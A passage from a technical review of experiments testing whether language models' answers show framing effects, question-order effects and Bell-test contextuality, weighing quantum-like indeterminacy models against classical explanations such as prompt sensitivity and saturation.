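
Huang also measured each model's attitude to each dilemma with rating scales, so that no yes-or-no answer was involved. On a scale from −1 to 1, the results typically varied by only about 0.14 across different versions of the rating question. In a separate test, the models stated their decisions in free text, and these decisions closely tracked the ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Huang then fitted the formula

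P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

where θ is the attitude from the ratings, m is the push from the word or its position, and s sets how gradually the answers change with the attitude. This is a random utility model with an added push from the wording. It implies that the push matters most when θ is close to zero, and Huang found this pattern. When a model had a strong attitude, its answers agreed under both versions of the question.

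These results are good evidence for a stable attitude that the form of the question distorts, at least in familiar moral dilemmas. A two-dimensional indeterminacy model can also produce a bias that is largest near a tie and vanishes for strong attitudes, if we treat the two wordings as frames at equal angles on either side of the line for the choice. But frames at 22.5 degrees, which give the maximum gap of 50 points at a tie, would lower even the firmest choice from 100% to 75% under both wordings. In Huang's experiments, answers based on strong attitudes were instead close to 0% or 100%.

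### Models that reason before answering

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models on three pairs of gambles and found that the models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff and were insensitive to the order of the options and to whether the gambles were in their gain or loss versions. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were sensitive to both. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning explained the difference between the groups.

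The gain and loss versions that Ge and colleagues call frames have different outcomes. In one pair, the gain version offers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500, and the loss version offers an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. They count a model as consistent if it takes the gamble in the gain version and the sure loss in the loss version, as an agent that maximizes its average payoff would. A cautious agent with a stable utility function could take the sure option both times and would count as inconsistent. The study is therefore good evidence that reasoning models calculate average payoffs, but it does not test whether they would respond to a change of description alone.

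Ge and colleagues also fitted a four-parameter version of prospect theory to the choices. For gambles with stated probabilities, the correlation between prediction and choice was at least 0.96 for the three leading reasoning models and between 0.55 and 0.87 for the conversational ones. The formula does not include the order of the options, so it cannot fit a model whose choices depend on that order.

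Some reasoning models respond strongly to the story around a choice. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, tested five models, including two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking. In a sports scenario, the five models together played safe in 89% of runs when the game was tied and took the biggest gamble in 86% when the team was 15 points behind. Both reasoning models showed this shift. In a scenario about changing careers, all five models shifted the other way, taking less risk in the loss version. When Payne gave o3 and GPT-4o the same choices in purely mathematical form, the effect disappeared. In the sports scenario, however, a tied game and a 15-point deficit are different situations, and a team about to lose has a good reason to gamble.

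Zhang and colleagues' experiment is a better test because its paired prompts describe the same probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which behaved like a payoff maximizer in Ge and colleagues' study, changed its recommendation in 33% of the matched cases. GPT-5, another reasoning model, also changed its recommendation in 33%, compared with 29% for the conversational GPT-4.1-mini and 63% for GPT-4o-mini. Both reasoning models were therefore still susceptible to framing, though much less so than GPT-4o-mini.

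Huang's results also show that reasoning has a partial effect. It reduced Sonnet 4.5's yes-no bias by 70 points, but in Sonnet 4.6 it removed the effect of position but not of the word. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 42 to 22 points. Asking for reasoning does not always produce it. For example, Sonnet 5 at its low-effort setting produced none in 99% of runs. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) similarly reports that more reasoning reduces, but does not eliminate, the changes in answers caused by adding irrelevant text to test questions.

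### Adding information

In the other part of their experiment, Chandramouli and Gernand let the models pick up to two, three or four of seven information cards to read before choosing an option. The cards covered topics such as cost, timing, reliability and the worst case. The table gives the gap between gain and loss wording in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
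|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Of the 18 gaps with cards, 17 were smaller than the same model's gap without cards, but only two were clearly below 10 points. In GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, the gap grew again as the limit rose from two cards to four. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak scenario in which "400 people will die for certain". With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs of that scenario and GPT-4o in 66%, while both chose it in at least 97% of runs of every other scenario.

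The smaller gaps do not necessarily mean that the models became less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, for example by mentioning a two-week delay or unknown side effects. With cards, the models already chose the safe option in 96% to 100% of gain runs, so a general push towards safety could raise only the rate under loss wording, which closes the gap. Researchers use the term saturation for cases like this, where a model gives nearly all its probability to one answer and a further effect can hardly show. The cards also described outcomes both as saved and as lost, so a model that opened the right ones read both wordings. Finally, the models chose in one step without cards but in two steps with them, which could have affected their answers.

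Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. When students had opened at most one card, their choices differed by 19 points between gain and loss wording. When they had opened more, there was no clear difference. But the students decided how many cards to open and always saw the two gain scenarios first, so this comparison cannot show that information reduced the framing effect in people.

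When Zhang and colleagues stated both the probability of success and the probability of failure in every prompt, recommendations changed in 7% of cases instead of 34%, about the same rate as when one wording was repeated. An instruction to work out both probabilities and rely on them reduced the rate only to 23%. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, had eight models consider an alternative wording, write fairness guidelines and revise their first answers. On a test of social stereotypes, this reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92%. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, however, simple instructions increased sensitivity to framing.

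The successful methods put both descriptions in the model's input, whichever one the user wrote. The prompt-sensitivity explanation predicts that this will help, because it makes the inputs for the two frames more alike. A fixed-utility account can also explain the improvement, if a complete description helps the model understand outcomes it already has preferences about.

### How well the indeterminacy model fits

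No published study appears to have fitted the indeterminacy model to framing data from language models. The closest test, by Kang, concerns the order of questions. But Chandramouli and Gernand's percentages are enough to check some of the model's limits.

Without cards, four of the six models have gaps above 50 points, the most that the two-dimensional version allows. This limit also applies to an average over four topics. The 95% intervals of GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick lie entirely above the limit, so at least these three models do not behave like two-dimensional agents. GPT-4o-mini's interval extends down to 48.7.

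A version with more dimensions can fit the gaps if the frames allow more ways of seeing the problem. Two are enough for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the reported percentages require at least three for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, four for Qwen3 and five for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama's unframed rate of safe choices would also have to be between about 20% and 25%. The theory doesn't explain why one model would have two ways of seeing the same four scenarios and another would have five.

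The theory has no ready explanation for the effect of the cards. One option is to treat reading the cards as another question that comes between the frame and the choice. In two dimensions, with the state at angle s, the frame at f and the cards at c, the probability of a safe choice is then

P = ½ [1 + cos(2s − 2f) cos(2f − 2c) cos 2c]

The product of the last two cosines is half the sum of cos 2f and cos(2f − 4c), so P can be at most ½ + ½P₀, where P₀ is the probability without cards. GPT-4o chose the safe option in 59% of loss runs without cards, so one extra question could raise the rate to at most 80%, but with four cards it was 94%. If each card counts as a separate question, the limit rises to about 91%, and the observed rate is within sampling error of that limit. However, that version requires four more angles, all with nearly ideal values, and the cards' arguments against the gamble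 could explain the change by themselves.

The theory does not predict that reasoning will remove the gap between the two frames, and it would have been equally compatible with a gap that grew. A defender could still describe the effect by supposing that reasoning leads a model to see the problem the same way under either wording, which would make the two frames' interference terms equal and so eliminate the gap.

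The finding closest to supporting the theory comes from a task without gains or losses. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, asked models to choose pronouns and added short pieces of context that should not have mattered. In 19% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, the answers depended on context more than the shifts in single answers could account for, which is called residual contextuality. Simple repetition of a pronoun did not explain this. The result rules out some simple classical accounts, but it does not favour indeterminate preferences over a classical process that responds to context.

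A better test of the theory would include a third version of each scenario that describes both what the safe option saves and what it loses. If we treat this complete description as the unframed case, the two-dimensional model could fail the test even when the framing gap is below 50 points. For instance, if a language model takes the safe option 80% of the time with the complete description, the theory predicts a rate between 40% and 90% under each partial description. A defender of the theory could dispute this baseline, but would then have to define an unframed choice.

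## Question-order experiments on language models

Many researchers have found that question order affects language models' survey answers, but only Kang appears to have tested whether those answers satisfy the QQ equality. Under this equality, the answers to two questions must disagree equally often whichever question comes first.

### The order of answers and the order of questions

Much of this research concerns the order of the answer options. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, to nine models in more than 167,000 simulated interviews. They changed the question wording and answer layout in ten ways. All nine models had a recency bias, choosing an option more often when it came last than when it came first. A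 2026 version of the study covers 18 models and 334,800 interviews, and Kang reports that almost all the models showed the bias.

*QSTN* (2025), a later paper from the same group, found that reversing the options or paraphrasing the question did more harm than swapping letters within a word. Larger models gave steadier answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answer by about a fifth of the scale's length. Wu and Griffiths's *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* found that the position of evidence biased the judgments of newer models more than those of their predecessors.

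These are cases of prompt sensitivity, not order effects, because no earlier question is involved. They still matter for question-order experiments because a model that favors whichever option comes last can produce answer patterns unrelated to the questions.

Fewer studies change the order of the questions, and their results vary by model. *CAPE* (2025) gave models personality tests in a continuing conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo had similar profiles in every order. The profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) varied whether questions about nearby or distant affordable housing came first. The order changed the estimated effect of distance in Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral models but had no clear effect on people. The study did not directly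 compare models with people, so it does not show that the models were more sensitive than people.

*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) put a whole questionnaire about media use into one prompt. Repeated runs in a fixed order differed by at most 2.8 points, and random ordering shifted four items by more than that. The average error compared with a real survey changed only from 16.8 to 14.8 points. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), GPT-5 and three other models gave different answers on many criteria when they judged the criteria together instead of separately.

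An order effect by itself counts against fixed types and against fixed utilities with independent error. But these studies compare only average answers, and to test the QQ equality, researchers also need to know how often the two answers in each pair disagree.

### How Kang measured pairs of answers

Kang tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba that answers without writing out any reasoning. Of the 18 question pairs, ten came from earlier surveys, including the Gallup questions about Clinton and Gore. Three replaced the names in a survey pair, for example with Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, to check whether the model was relying on memorized results. The other five were new, including one about whether each of two job candidates should get an interview.

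For the 13 survey and name-swapped pairs, the model had to answer with a single letter. Each turn began with a legend, such as "A = A few" and "B = Many" for the question of how many white people dislike black people. The software read the probabilities of the two letters directly, so there was no sampling error. It then made two copies of the conversation, one with each possible answer written in as the model's own, and read the probabilities for the second question in both copies. For Clinton and Gore, for example,

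P(Clinton yes, then Gore no) = P(Clinton yes) × P(Gore no, with "yes" to Clinton in the transcript)

Repeating the procedure with the questions reversed provides all the data needed to test the QQ equality. It also shows how the model would answer the second question after an answer to the first that it would almost never give.

A model may favor answers with a particular letter label, regardless of their content. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and found a preference for answers labeled A. When they randomized the order of the answers, the models' responses became close to uniformly random.

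Kang therefore ran each lettered pair twice, swapping the letters the second time. Kang then translated the letters back into answers and averaged the two runs. The swap also reversed the order of the answers in the legend, so it cannot separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. Huang's experiments on yes-no bias varied letter and position independently. The five new pairs used "yes" and "no" as labels, with no swap.

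A pair satisfies the equality in this experiment if the disagreement rates in the two orders differ by no more than 2 percentage points. This standard would be too strict for a survey of people, because surveys have sampling error and probabilities read directly from a model do not.

The measurements seem sound. The model put almost all its probability on the two permitted answers. For two of the pairs, Kang also sampled 200 sets of answers in each order, and the results matched the probabilities.

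### Thirteen violations and five passes

Thirteen pairs violated the equality and 5 satisfied it, after averaging the results for pairs that had two labelings. Eleven of the violations were at least 18 points. The table shows six of the lettered pairs. A positive difference means that the answers disagreed more often when the question listed first in the pair was asked first. The last column adds the two questions' shifts in average "yes" (or equivalent) rate between first and second position. All figures are in percentage points.

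| Question pair | Difference, original labels | Difference, swapped labels | Average difference | Combined order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are Clinton and Gore honest? | −56 | +92 | +18 | 74 |
| Are Blair and Brown honest? | +36 | 0 | +18 | 80 |
| A pair from a 1995 survey | +96 | +100 | +98 | 98 |
| A pair from the Cold War era | −96 | −50 | −73 | 73 |
| Hostility between white and black people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
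| A pair about reciprocity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 |

The Clinton and Gore questions show how much the labels matter. With the original labels, the model's two answers disagreed 56 points more often when the Gore question came first. The swap changed only the letters for "yes" and "no" and the order in which the legend listed them, but afterward the answers disagreed 92 points more often when the Clinton question came first. Because the two effects run in opposite directions, they average to only 18 points, much less than the effect in either run.

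Averages can also make different behavior look the same. The Blair and Brown pair has the same average difference as Clinton and Gore, but its average comes from a 36-point violation under one labeling and none under the other.

The model's order effects also ran in the opposite direction to the human ones. On average, its rating of Clinton was 28 points lower when the Clinton question came second, and its rating of Gore was 46 points higher when the Gore question came second. In the Gallup poll, Clinton's rating rose in second position and Gore's fell.

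Eight of the 13 violations came from lettered pairs. Four of these eight, including Blair and Brown, satisfied the equality under one labeling and violated it under the other. In two more, including Clinton and Gore, the difference changed sign between labelings. Only the 1995 pair and the Cold War pair violated the equality in the same direction under both labelings, so they are the strongest evidence against it in this experiment. The five new pairs all violated it too, but without a label swap we can't tell how much their labels contributed.

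None of the 18 pairs showed confirmed residual contextuality, which requires disagreement to change by more than the combined order effects. Sixteen were within this limit, and two were too close to it to classify. Several violations were close to the limit. A pair reaches the limit if the order changes only one of the two answers and always turns agreement into disagreement, because the disagreement rate then changes by exactly as much as the "yes" rate for that question. The Cold War pair almost fits this pattern, with one "yes" rate shifting by 73 points and the other by less than 1.

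### The reciprocity pair

The reciprocity pair satisfies the QQ equality despite large order effects, which is the combination that proponents of the indeterminacy model look for. Averaged over the two labelings, its results were:

| Order | Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, yes | No, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question, then second | 39% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Second question, then first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

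Each question gets 39% "yes" answers in one order and none in the other. Yet the two answers never disagree in either order, so the equality holds.

Kang points out that passing this test does not show that the projection model can reproduce all the percentages. It cannot do so in any number of dimensions. When the second question was asked first, the language model was certain to answer "no". In the projection model, an answer that is already certain does not change the state. The first question should therefore still get 39% "yes" answers when asked second, but it got none. The same contradiction appears under each labeling separately.

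The table exactly matches what would happen if the model answered whichever question came first and then repeated that answer for the other. When question 1 comes first, the model answers "yes" 39% of the time and gives the same answer to question 2, whether "yes" or "no". When question 2 comes first, it always answers "no" to both.

Both questions in a conversation used the same legend, so the model may have repeated its judgment or only the letter. Changing the legend between the two turns would help distinguish these explanations. The legend did affect the first answer, as the model said "yes" to the first question about 68% of the time under one legend and 9% under the other.

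### What a violation rules out

A violation rules out the standard projection model, in any number of dimensions, for that pair of questions under those prompts. Broader quantum models that replace the simple projection rule with imprecise measurements or other quantum instruments remain possible.

A defender could also object that the first question stays in the model's input, where it could influence the second answer as the background information did in Gallup's poll about Pete Rose and Joe Jackson. A control condition that includes the first question without an answer would help separate the effect of the question's text from the effect of answering it.

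A violation does not show which process produced the answers either. The cause could be an unbalanced repetition habit or a response to the letters. Kang gives formulas for two such habits but does not fit them to the data. Fitting them would require a group of question pairs that share the same habits and have less certain answers.

### Why nearly certain answers are a problem

In this experiment, a pair is saturated if more than half of its measurements gave one answer a probability above 99%. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated, and all 18 were when the threshold was lowered to 95%.

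Kang also asked the model to answer eight of the pairs as an average American survey respondent in the year of the original survey, such as 1997 for Clinton and Gore. Seven were still saturated. The persona changed many answers without making them less certain. For one pair from a 1979 survey, the difference in disagreement between the two orders rose from about 1 point to 100, so the answers always disagreed in one order and never in the other.

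If a model is completely certain of every answer, each question order always produces the same pair of answers, which either agree or disagree. The disagreement rate for each order is therefore 0% or 100%, and the difference between the orders can only be −100, 0 or +100 percentage points. A poll of people can show a more complicated pattern of divided opinion.

The indeterminacy model also makes a simpler prediction, that such an agent will show no order effects. If the first answer is already certain, giving it does not change the state, so it cannot change the next answer. An order effect therefore refutes the projection model whether or not the QQ equality holds. If there is no order effect, fixed types explain the answers just as well. Three of the five pairs that satisfied the equality had almost no order effect, with combined order effects below 1 point. One of them was the pair about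 affirmative action for racial minorities and for women.

Saturation therefore mainly prevents the experiments from supporting the theory. Support would require uncertain first answers, clear order effects and equal disagreement, but few first answers were uncertain. A defender could reply that a model with 99% of its probability on one answer was never undecided, so a theory of undecided agents does not apply to it. In that case, indeterminacy does not explain why these nearly certain answers change with the order.

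Kang's experiment was not designed to find the cause of the saturation. Training a model to follow instructions may encourage firm answers, and the single-letter format may favor one label. The model might also have strong preferences on some questions, but such preferences cannot explain answers that flip when the labels are swapped.

### A more informative test

The first step would be to choose questions to which a model gives uncertain answers, before looking at order effects. Raising the temperature would spread out the probabilities, but it is a poor substitute because the result could depend on the temperature chosen. In Kang's example of a repetition habit, the disagreement rate is 27% in both orders at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the same scores give rates of 14.0% and 16.5%, a difference that counts as a violation under the 2-point rule.

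Base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, are a natural alternative. Kang cites evidence that their probabilities on multiple-choice questions are often better calibrated, meaning that they more closely match how often the answers are right. But the near-uniform responses that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in 2023 show that uncertain answers are not enough. The answers also need to depend on the question's content and stay much the same when the labels change.

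An experiment could also combine many personas or several models, which would be closer to a poll of people with different opinions. The mixture must be the same in both question orders, or the disagreement rates can differ between the orders even though every persona satisfies the equality.

A mixture of personas can also hide the problem it was meant to solve. Suppose 60 personas are certain to say "yes" to a question and 40 are certain to say "no". The group's answers are split 60 to 40, but no persona is undecided, so projection still predicts no order effect for any of them. If the group showed an order effect and satisfied the QQ equality, the result would seem to support the theory even though the individual personas contradicted it. Kang therefore recommends reporting the results for each persona or model alongside the total. Sampling one model repeatedly, however, measures the uncertainty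 in that model's answers without creating a population.

A good test would also vary the labels and their positions separately, and include the control with an unanswered first question. Running it on several models of different sizes, before and after instruction training, could show whether saturation comes from the training, the answer format or the questions.

### A later study of 22 models

In November 2026, a larger study, *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026), used part of this design. It tested 22 open models, three of them base models, with between 0.5 billion and about 73 billion weights. The test had 3,600 ordered pairs of questions on 120 subjects. In one pair, "Is chess a sport?" was followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" As in Kang's experiment, Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation, once as "yes" and once as "no".

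Armstrong measured how much the first answer changed the log-odds of the second, but did not test the QQ equality. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". They remain informative when answers are nearly certain, because a change from 99% to 99.9% is as large in log-odds as a change from 50% to 91%.

Both versions of each conversation contain the same first question, so any difference in the response to the second question must come from the first answer. The first answer changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest.

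The second answer moved towards the first in some question pairs and away from it in others. In the three base models, a "yes" to the first question made a "yes" to the second more likely in 63%, 74% and 93% of pairs. In the matching instruction-trained versions, the figures were 44%, 52% and 48%. Plain repetition of the first answer cannot explain the many pairs in which the second moved away from it.

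The model that Kang tested was among the 22. Its second answer moved towards the first in only 12% of pairs when its instructions described it as a survey respondent, compared with 81% when they described it as a helpful assistant. Repetition fits the reciprocity pair, but this model evidently does not repeat its first answer in general. A result from one set of instructions may not carry over to another.

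One of Armstrong's findings also fits poorly with the two-dimensional indeterminacy model. In that model, the four switching rates are equal, so the first answer should shift the log-odds of the second by the same amount in both orders. Armstrong found that the direction of the shift depended mainly on which question came second. This suggests that the effect often changes when the questions are swapped, although Armstrong did not compare the two orders pair by pair.

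Saturation was common here too. When the 19 instruction-trained models received the second question on its own, they put at least 99% of the probability on one answer in 23,050 of 34,200 test pairs. Kang's model did so in 1,575 of 1,800. But Qwen3-0.6B put less than 90% on its preferred answer in all but 5 of its 1,800 pairs, and the much larger Llama-3.1-8B did so in 550. Armstrong gives no such figures for the base models, so it is unclear whether they would avoid saturation.

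The study covers both question orders, both possible first answers, and each question asked on its own. The QQ equality requires these measurements, and thousands of the question pairs have uncertain answers, but nobody appears to have published the calculation.

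## Bell tests and probability-rule tests on language models

Researchers have also looked for indeterminacy in language models with two kinds of test that do not depend on question order. A Bell test checks whether the answers to several pairs of questions could all come from one set of fixed answers. A probability-rule test checks whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other, such as whether it ever rates two events happening together as more likely than one of them happening.

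### How a Bell test works

The physicist John Bell devised the original test in 1964. The usual version, called CHSH after the four physicists who published it in 1969, uses four questions with two possible answers each. Questions A and A′ concern one thing, and B and B′ concern another. The experimenter always asks one question from each pair and scores each answer as +1 or −1. For each of the four combinations, E is the average product of the two scores, which is +1 if the answers always match and −1 if they always differ. The overall score is

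S = E(A′B′) + E(A′B) + E(AB′) − E(AB)

Suppose an agent has fixed answers a, a′, b and b′. Its score is then

a′(b′ + b) + a(b′ − b)

Since b and b′ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. Every such agent therefore scores 2 or −2, and the average over any mixture of agents lies between these values. The limit also applies to partly random answers, as long as each answer doesn't depend on which other question is asked with it. Quantum theory allows scores up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and the formula allows at most 4.

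In physics, the two questions are measurements on particles so far apart that the choice of one measurement cannot affect the result of the other in time. A language model reads both questions in one prompt, so either question can influence the answer to the other.

### Animals and their sounds

*Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to the phrase "The Animal Acts", in which "acts" means making a sound. Question A offers a horse or a bear, and A′ a tiger or a cat. Question B offers growls or whinnies, and B′ snorts or meows. For each pairing of an A question with a B question, the test subject picks the best example of the phrase from four sentences, such as "The Horse Growls". In an earlier experiment, the answers of 81 people gave a score of 2.42.

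When the researchers guided ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Thinking) and Gemini 1.5 Pro through the four combinations in conversation, both scored 4. They then had each model answer 81 times across eight sessions. With a prompt that encouraged imagination, ChatGPT scored 2.25 and Gemini 2.12. Without that encouragement, ChatGPT scored 3.09 and Gemini 4. Each session contained several rounds of answers, so the 81 answers are not independent. The table shows ChatGPT's most frequent choices with the imaginative prompt.

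| Animals | Sounds | Most frequent choices | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or bear | Growls or whinnies | Horse whinnies 48%, bear growls 42% | −0.80 |
| Horse or bear | Snorts or meows | Horse snorts 63%, bear snorts 32% | +0.28 |
| Tiger or cat | Growls or whinnies | Tiger growls 62%, cat growls 38% | +0.24 |
| Tiger or cat | Snorts or meows | Cat meows 81%, tiger snorts 15% | +0.93 |

Aerts and colleagues conclude that no classical probability model can produce these answers, and that combined words are "entangled", meaning they behave differently together than alone.

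### When one word changes the choice of the other

ChatGPT chose the tiger over the cat 62% of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, but only 15% of the time when they were snorts and meows, because cats meow. The proof that scores cannot exceed 2 assumes that the answer to A′, the choice between tiger and cat, is the same whichever B question comes with it. *Stochastic Unrelatedness, Couplings, and Contextuality* (2015) points out that the limit cannot be derived without this assumption, so a score above 2 has no special significance here.

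*On selective influences, marginal selectivity, and Bell/CHSH inequalities* (2012) raised the same objection to the human results. In all four cases, the share of people choosing a word depended on its partner. That alone ruled out partner-independent answers, without the 2.42. *Context-Content Systems of Random Variables* (2015) calls such shifts direct influences and considers them no more puzzling than a question's influence on its own answer.

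Aerts and colleagues accept that the rates shift. In their 2026 paper, they reply that stable rates matter when physicists want to rule out signals across space, whereas they themselves are interested in how words form a whole. This is a reasonable description of language, but it also fits a classical model in which each word affects the choice of the other.

The correction used earlier for pairs of questions extends to Bell tests. Let Δ be the total change in the four average answers when their partners change. Since answers are scored +1 or −1, a shift of 10 percentage points counts as 0.2. By the criterion in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (2018), contextuality remains only if the score exceeds 2 by more than Δ. The published percentages give these values:

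| Answers from | S | Excess over 2 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 people | 2.42 | 0.42 | 3.78 |
| ChatGPT, imaginative prompt | 2.25 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| ChatGPT, neutral prompt | 3.09 | 1.09 | 4.50 |

In every row, the shifts are much larger than the excess. Shifts could account for even a score of 4 if a model always gave the same answer to each combination. No fixed set of answers can match in three combinations and differ in the fourth, so at least one answer would have to flip when its partner changed. That flip alone adds 2 to Δ, which covers the whole excess.

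High scores can also occur without anyone making a choice. *Bell's Inequalities and Entanglement in Corpora of Italian Language* (2025) reports scores above 2 from word combinations in three large collections of Italian text. A language model could therefore reach such scores by reproducing which words usually occur together in its training text.

According to *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, a 2018 experiment based on the story of the Snow Queen was the first to show clearly that people can exhibit contextuality beyond direct influences. Direct influences explained all the context dependence in the earlier behavioral studies that researchers had reanalyzed.

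### Thirty-two models and four personas

In *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) ran a different Bell test on 32 models. Four separate copies of a model read a sentence containing two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat". Each copy had its own persona: a foreign surgeon for A, a bus driver for A′, a sales executive for B, and someone haunted by past mistakes for B′. Another model call sorted each interpretation into one of the word's two main meanings, and the researchers computed the score by comparing the interpretations across personas.

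The researchers varied the temperature and two other sampling settings, and ran ten trials of each configuration. Of 1,621 usable configurations, 577 (36%) had a score with an absolute value above 2. The scores ranged from about 0.3 to 4 and clustered near 2. The share above 2 varied from 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% for the small model Cogito 3B. Neither model size nor any single setting had a consistent effect.

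The four copies share no information, so direct influence can't explain these scores. But this also means that each copy's answer depends only on its own persona, the sentence and its own random sampling, so the true score cannot exceed 2 if all four comparisons use the same mix of sentences.

Chance is a more likely explanation. If each comparison uses ten fresh pairs of interpretations, sampling error can typically move a score by up to about 0.6. Agostino and colleagues report standard deviations within models of 0.22 to 0.64. If all four comparisons use the same interpretations, a valid score cannot exceed 2, so a higher one would have to come from the way it was calculated.

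The results of the same group's earlier study, *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2025), also look like chance. Two runs of five trials each scored 2.8 and 1.2. Runs of 10 to 50 trials scored between 2.0 and 2.44, and the longest, with 200 trials, scored 1.83. Agostino and colleagues also cautioned that direct influences could produce scores above 2.

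### Tests that correct for direct influence

Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, applied two corrections for shifting answer rates to BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. They used 51,966,480 sets of three sentences about pairs of nouns, such as an apple and a strawberry. In one sentence the red fruit is the round one, in another the round fruit is the sweet one, and in the third the sweet fruit is not the red one. No single assignment of colors, shapes and tastes fits all three. They found that 71.1% of the sets were contextual under the correction described above, adapted to three questions, but only 0.148% were under a stricter correction.

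The first test is easy to pass because BERT supplies one probability per sentence, and the words "the same one" or "the other one" fix the second answer. Suppose BERT fills the blank with "apple" 99% of the time in every sentence. The red fruit then has a 99% probability of being the apple in the first sentence, but only 1% in the third, where it is "the other one". This shift makes Δ equal to 1.96. A set counts as contextual if Δ is below 2, so this one passes, though it would fail if BERT were 100% certain.

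The results peak at a Δ of 2. Lo and colleagues suggest this is because BERT often picks the same noun in all three sentences. Much of the reported contextuality may therefore be tiny, and all of it depends on a contradiction the researchers wrote into the sentences.

The pronoun experiment by Kumar and colleagues does not build in the contradiction. In a typical item, one sentence gives a customer a pronoun, and the model chooses "he" or "she" for a mechanic in another. The customer's gender is not evidence of the mechanic's. The contextual cases mentioned earlier made up between 19% (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 52% (Phi-4) of 180 such pairs.

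A pair counts if it passes with either order of the two pronoun options, so it has two chances to pass. In GPT-OSS 20B, more than a quarter of the pairs passed with the masculine option first, but only 3% did with the feminine option first.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that in these cases a model has no stable bias for context to shift, and constructs its bias anew each time. This has an ordinary causal interpretation, although it sounds like indeterminacy. *Relating Causal and Probabilistic Approaches to Contextuality* (2019) proves that a system is contextual in this sense exactly when explaining it requires direct influences that don't show up in the averages. Such influences are unsurprising in a language model.

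*Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing* (Luong Tuan, 2026) found no contextuality in models' business decisions after correcting for shifts in their answer rates. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B judged invented cases on four points, two at a time: whether an action was permitted, whether it was risky, whether to escalate it, and whether the evidence was ready. The corrected result was zero in all 16 groups of answers. In one insurance case, Gemma scored 3.83, but shifts in its answer rates accounted for the entire excess of 1.83 over the limit of 2.

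This result is less informative than it looks. The models answered each pair of questions only 12 times per condition, at a temperature of 0.2, and in all 64 sets of answers at least one of the two answers never varied. Luong Tuan proves that a group with even one constant answer cannot show any remaining contextuality. The constant answers might still vary with more samples, because an answer with a 10% probability fails to appear in 12 draws about 28% of the time.

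By the same proof, ChatGPT's answers about animals could not have shown contextuality with either prompt. With the imaginative prompt, ChatGPT always chose growls over whinnies when the animals were a tiger and a cat. With the neutral prompt, it always chose snorts over meows when they were a horse and a bear. Saturation therefore limits Bell tests as well as question-order tests.

### GPT-5 and the rules of probability

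Earlier models such as GPT-3 often committed the conjunction fallacy. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) tested whether GPT-5 also commits it, using questions about the 2020 US presidential election from an earlier study of people. For example, they asked how likely Joe Biden was to win Ohio, to win both Ohio and Missouri, or to win at least one of them. GPT-5 took on the age, gender, education and home state of each of 553 participants and made 78 judgments for each, or 43,134 in total.

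A conjunction error, like the one in the Linda problem, is a double error if "A and B" gets a higher probability than each event alone. A disjunction error occurs when "A or B" gets a lower probability than one of the events. The table also shows how closely the estimates satisfied complementarity, the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add to 100%.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
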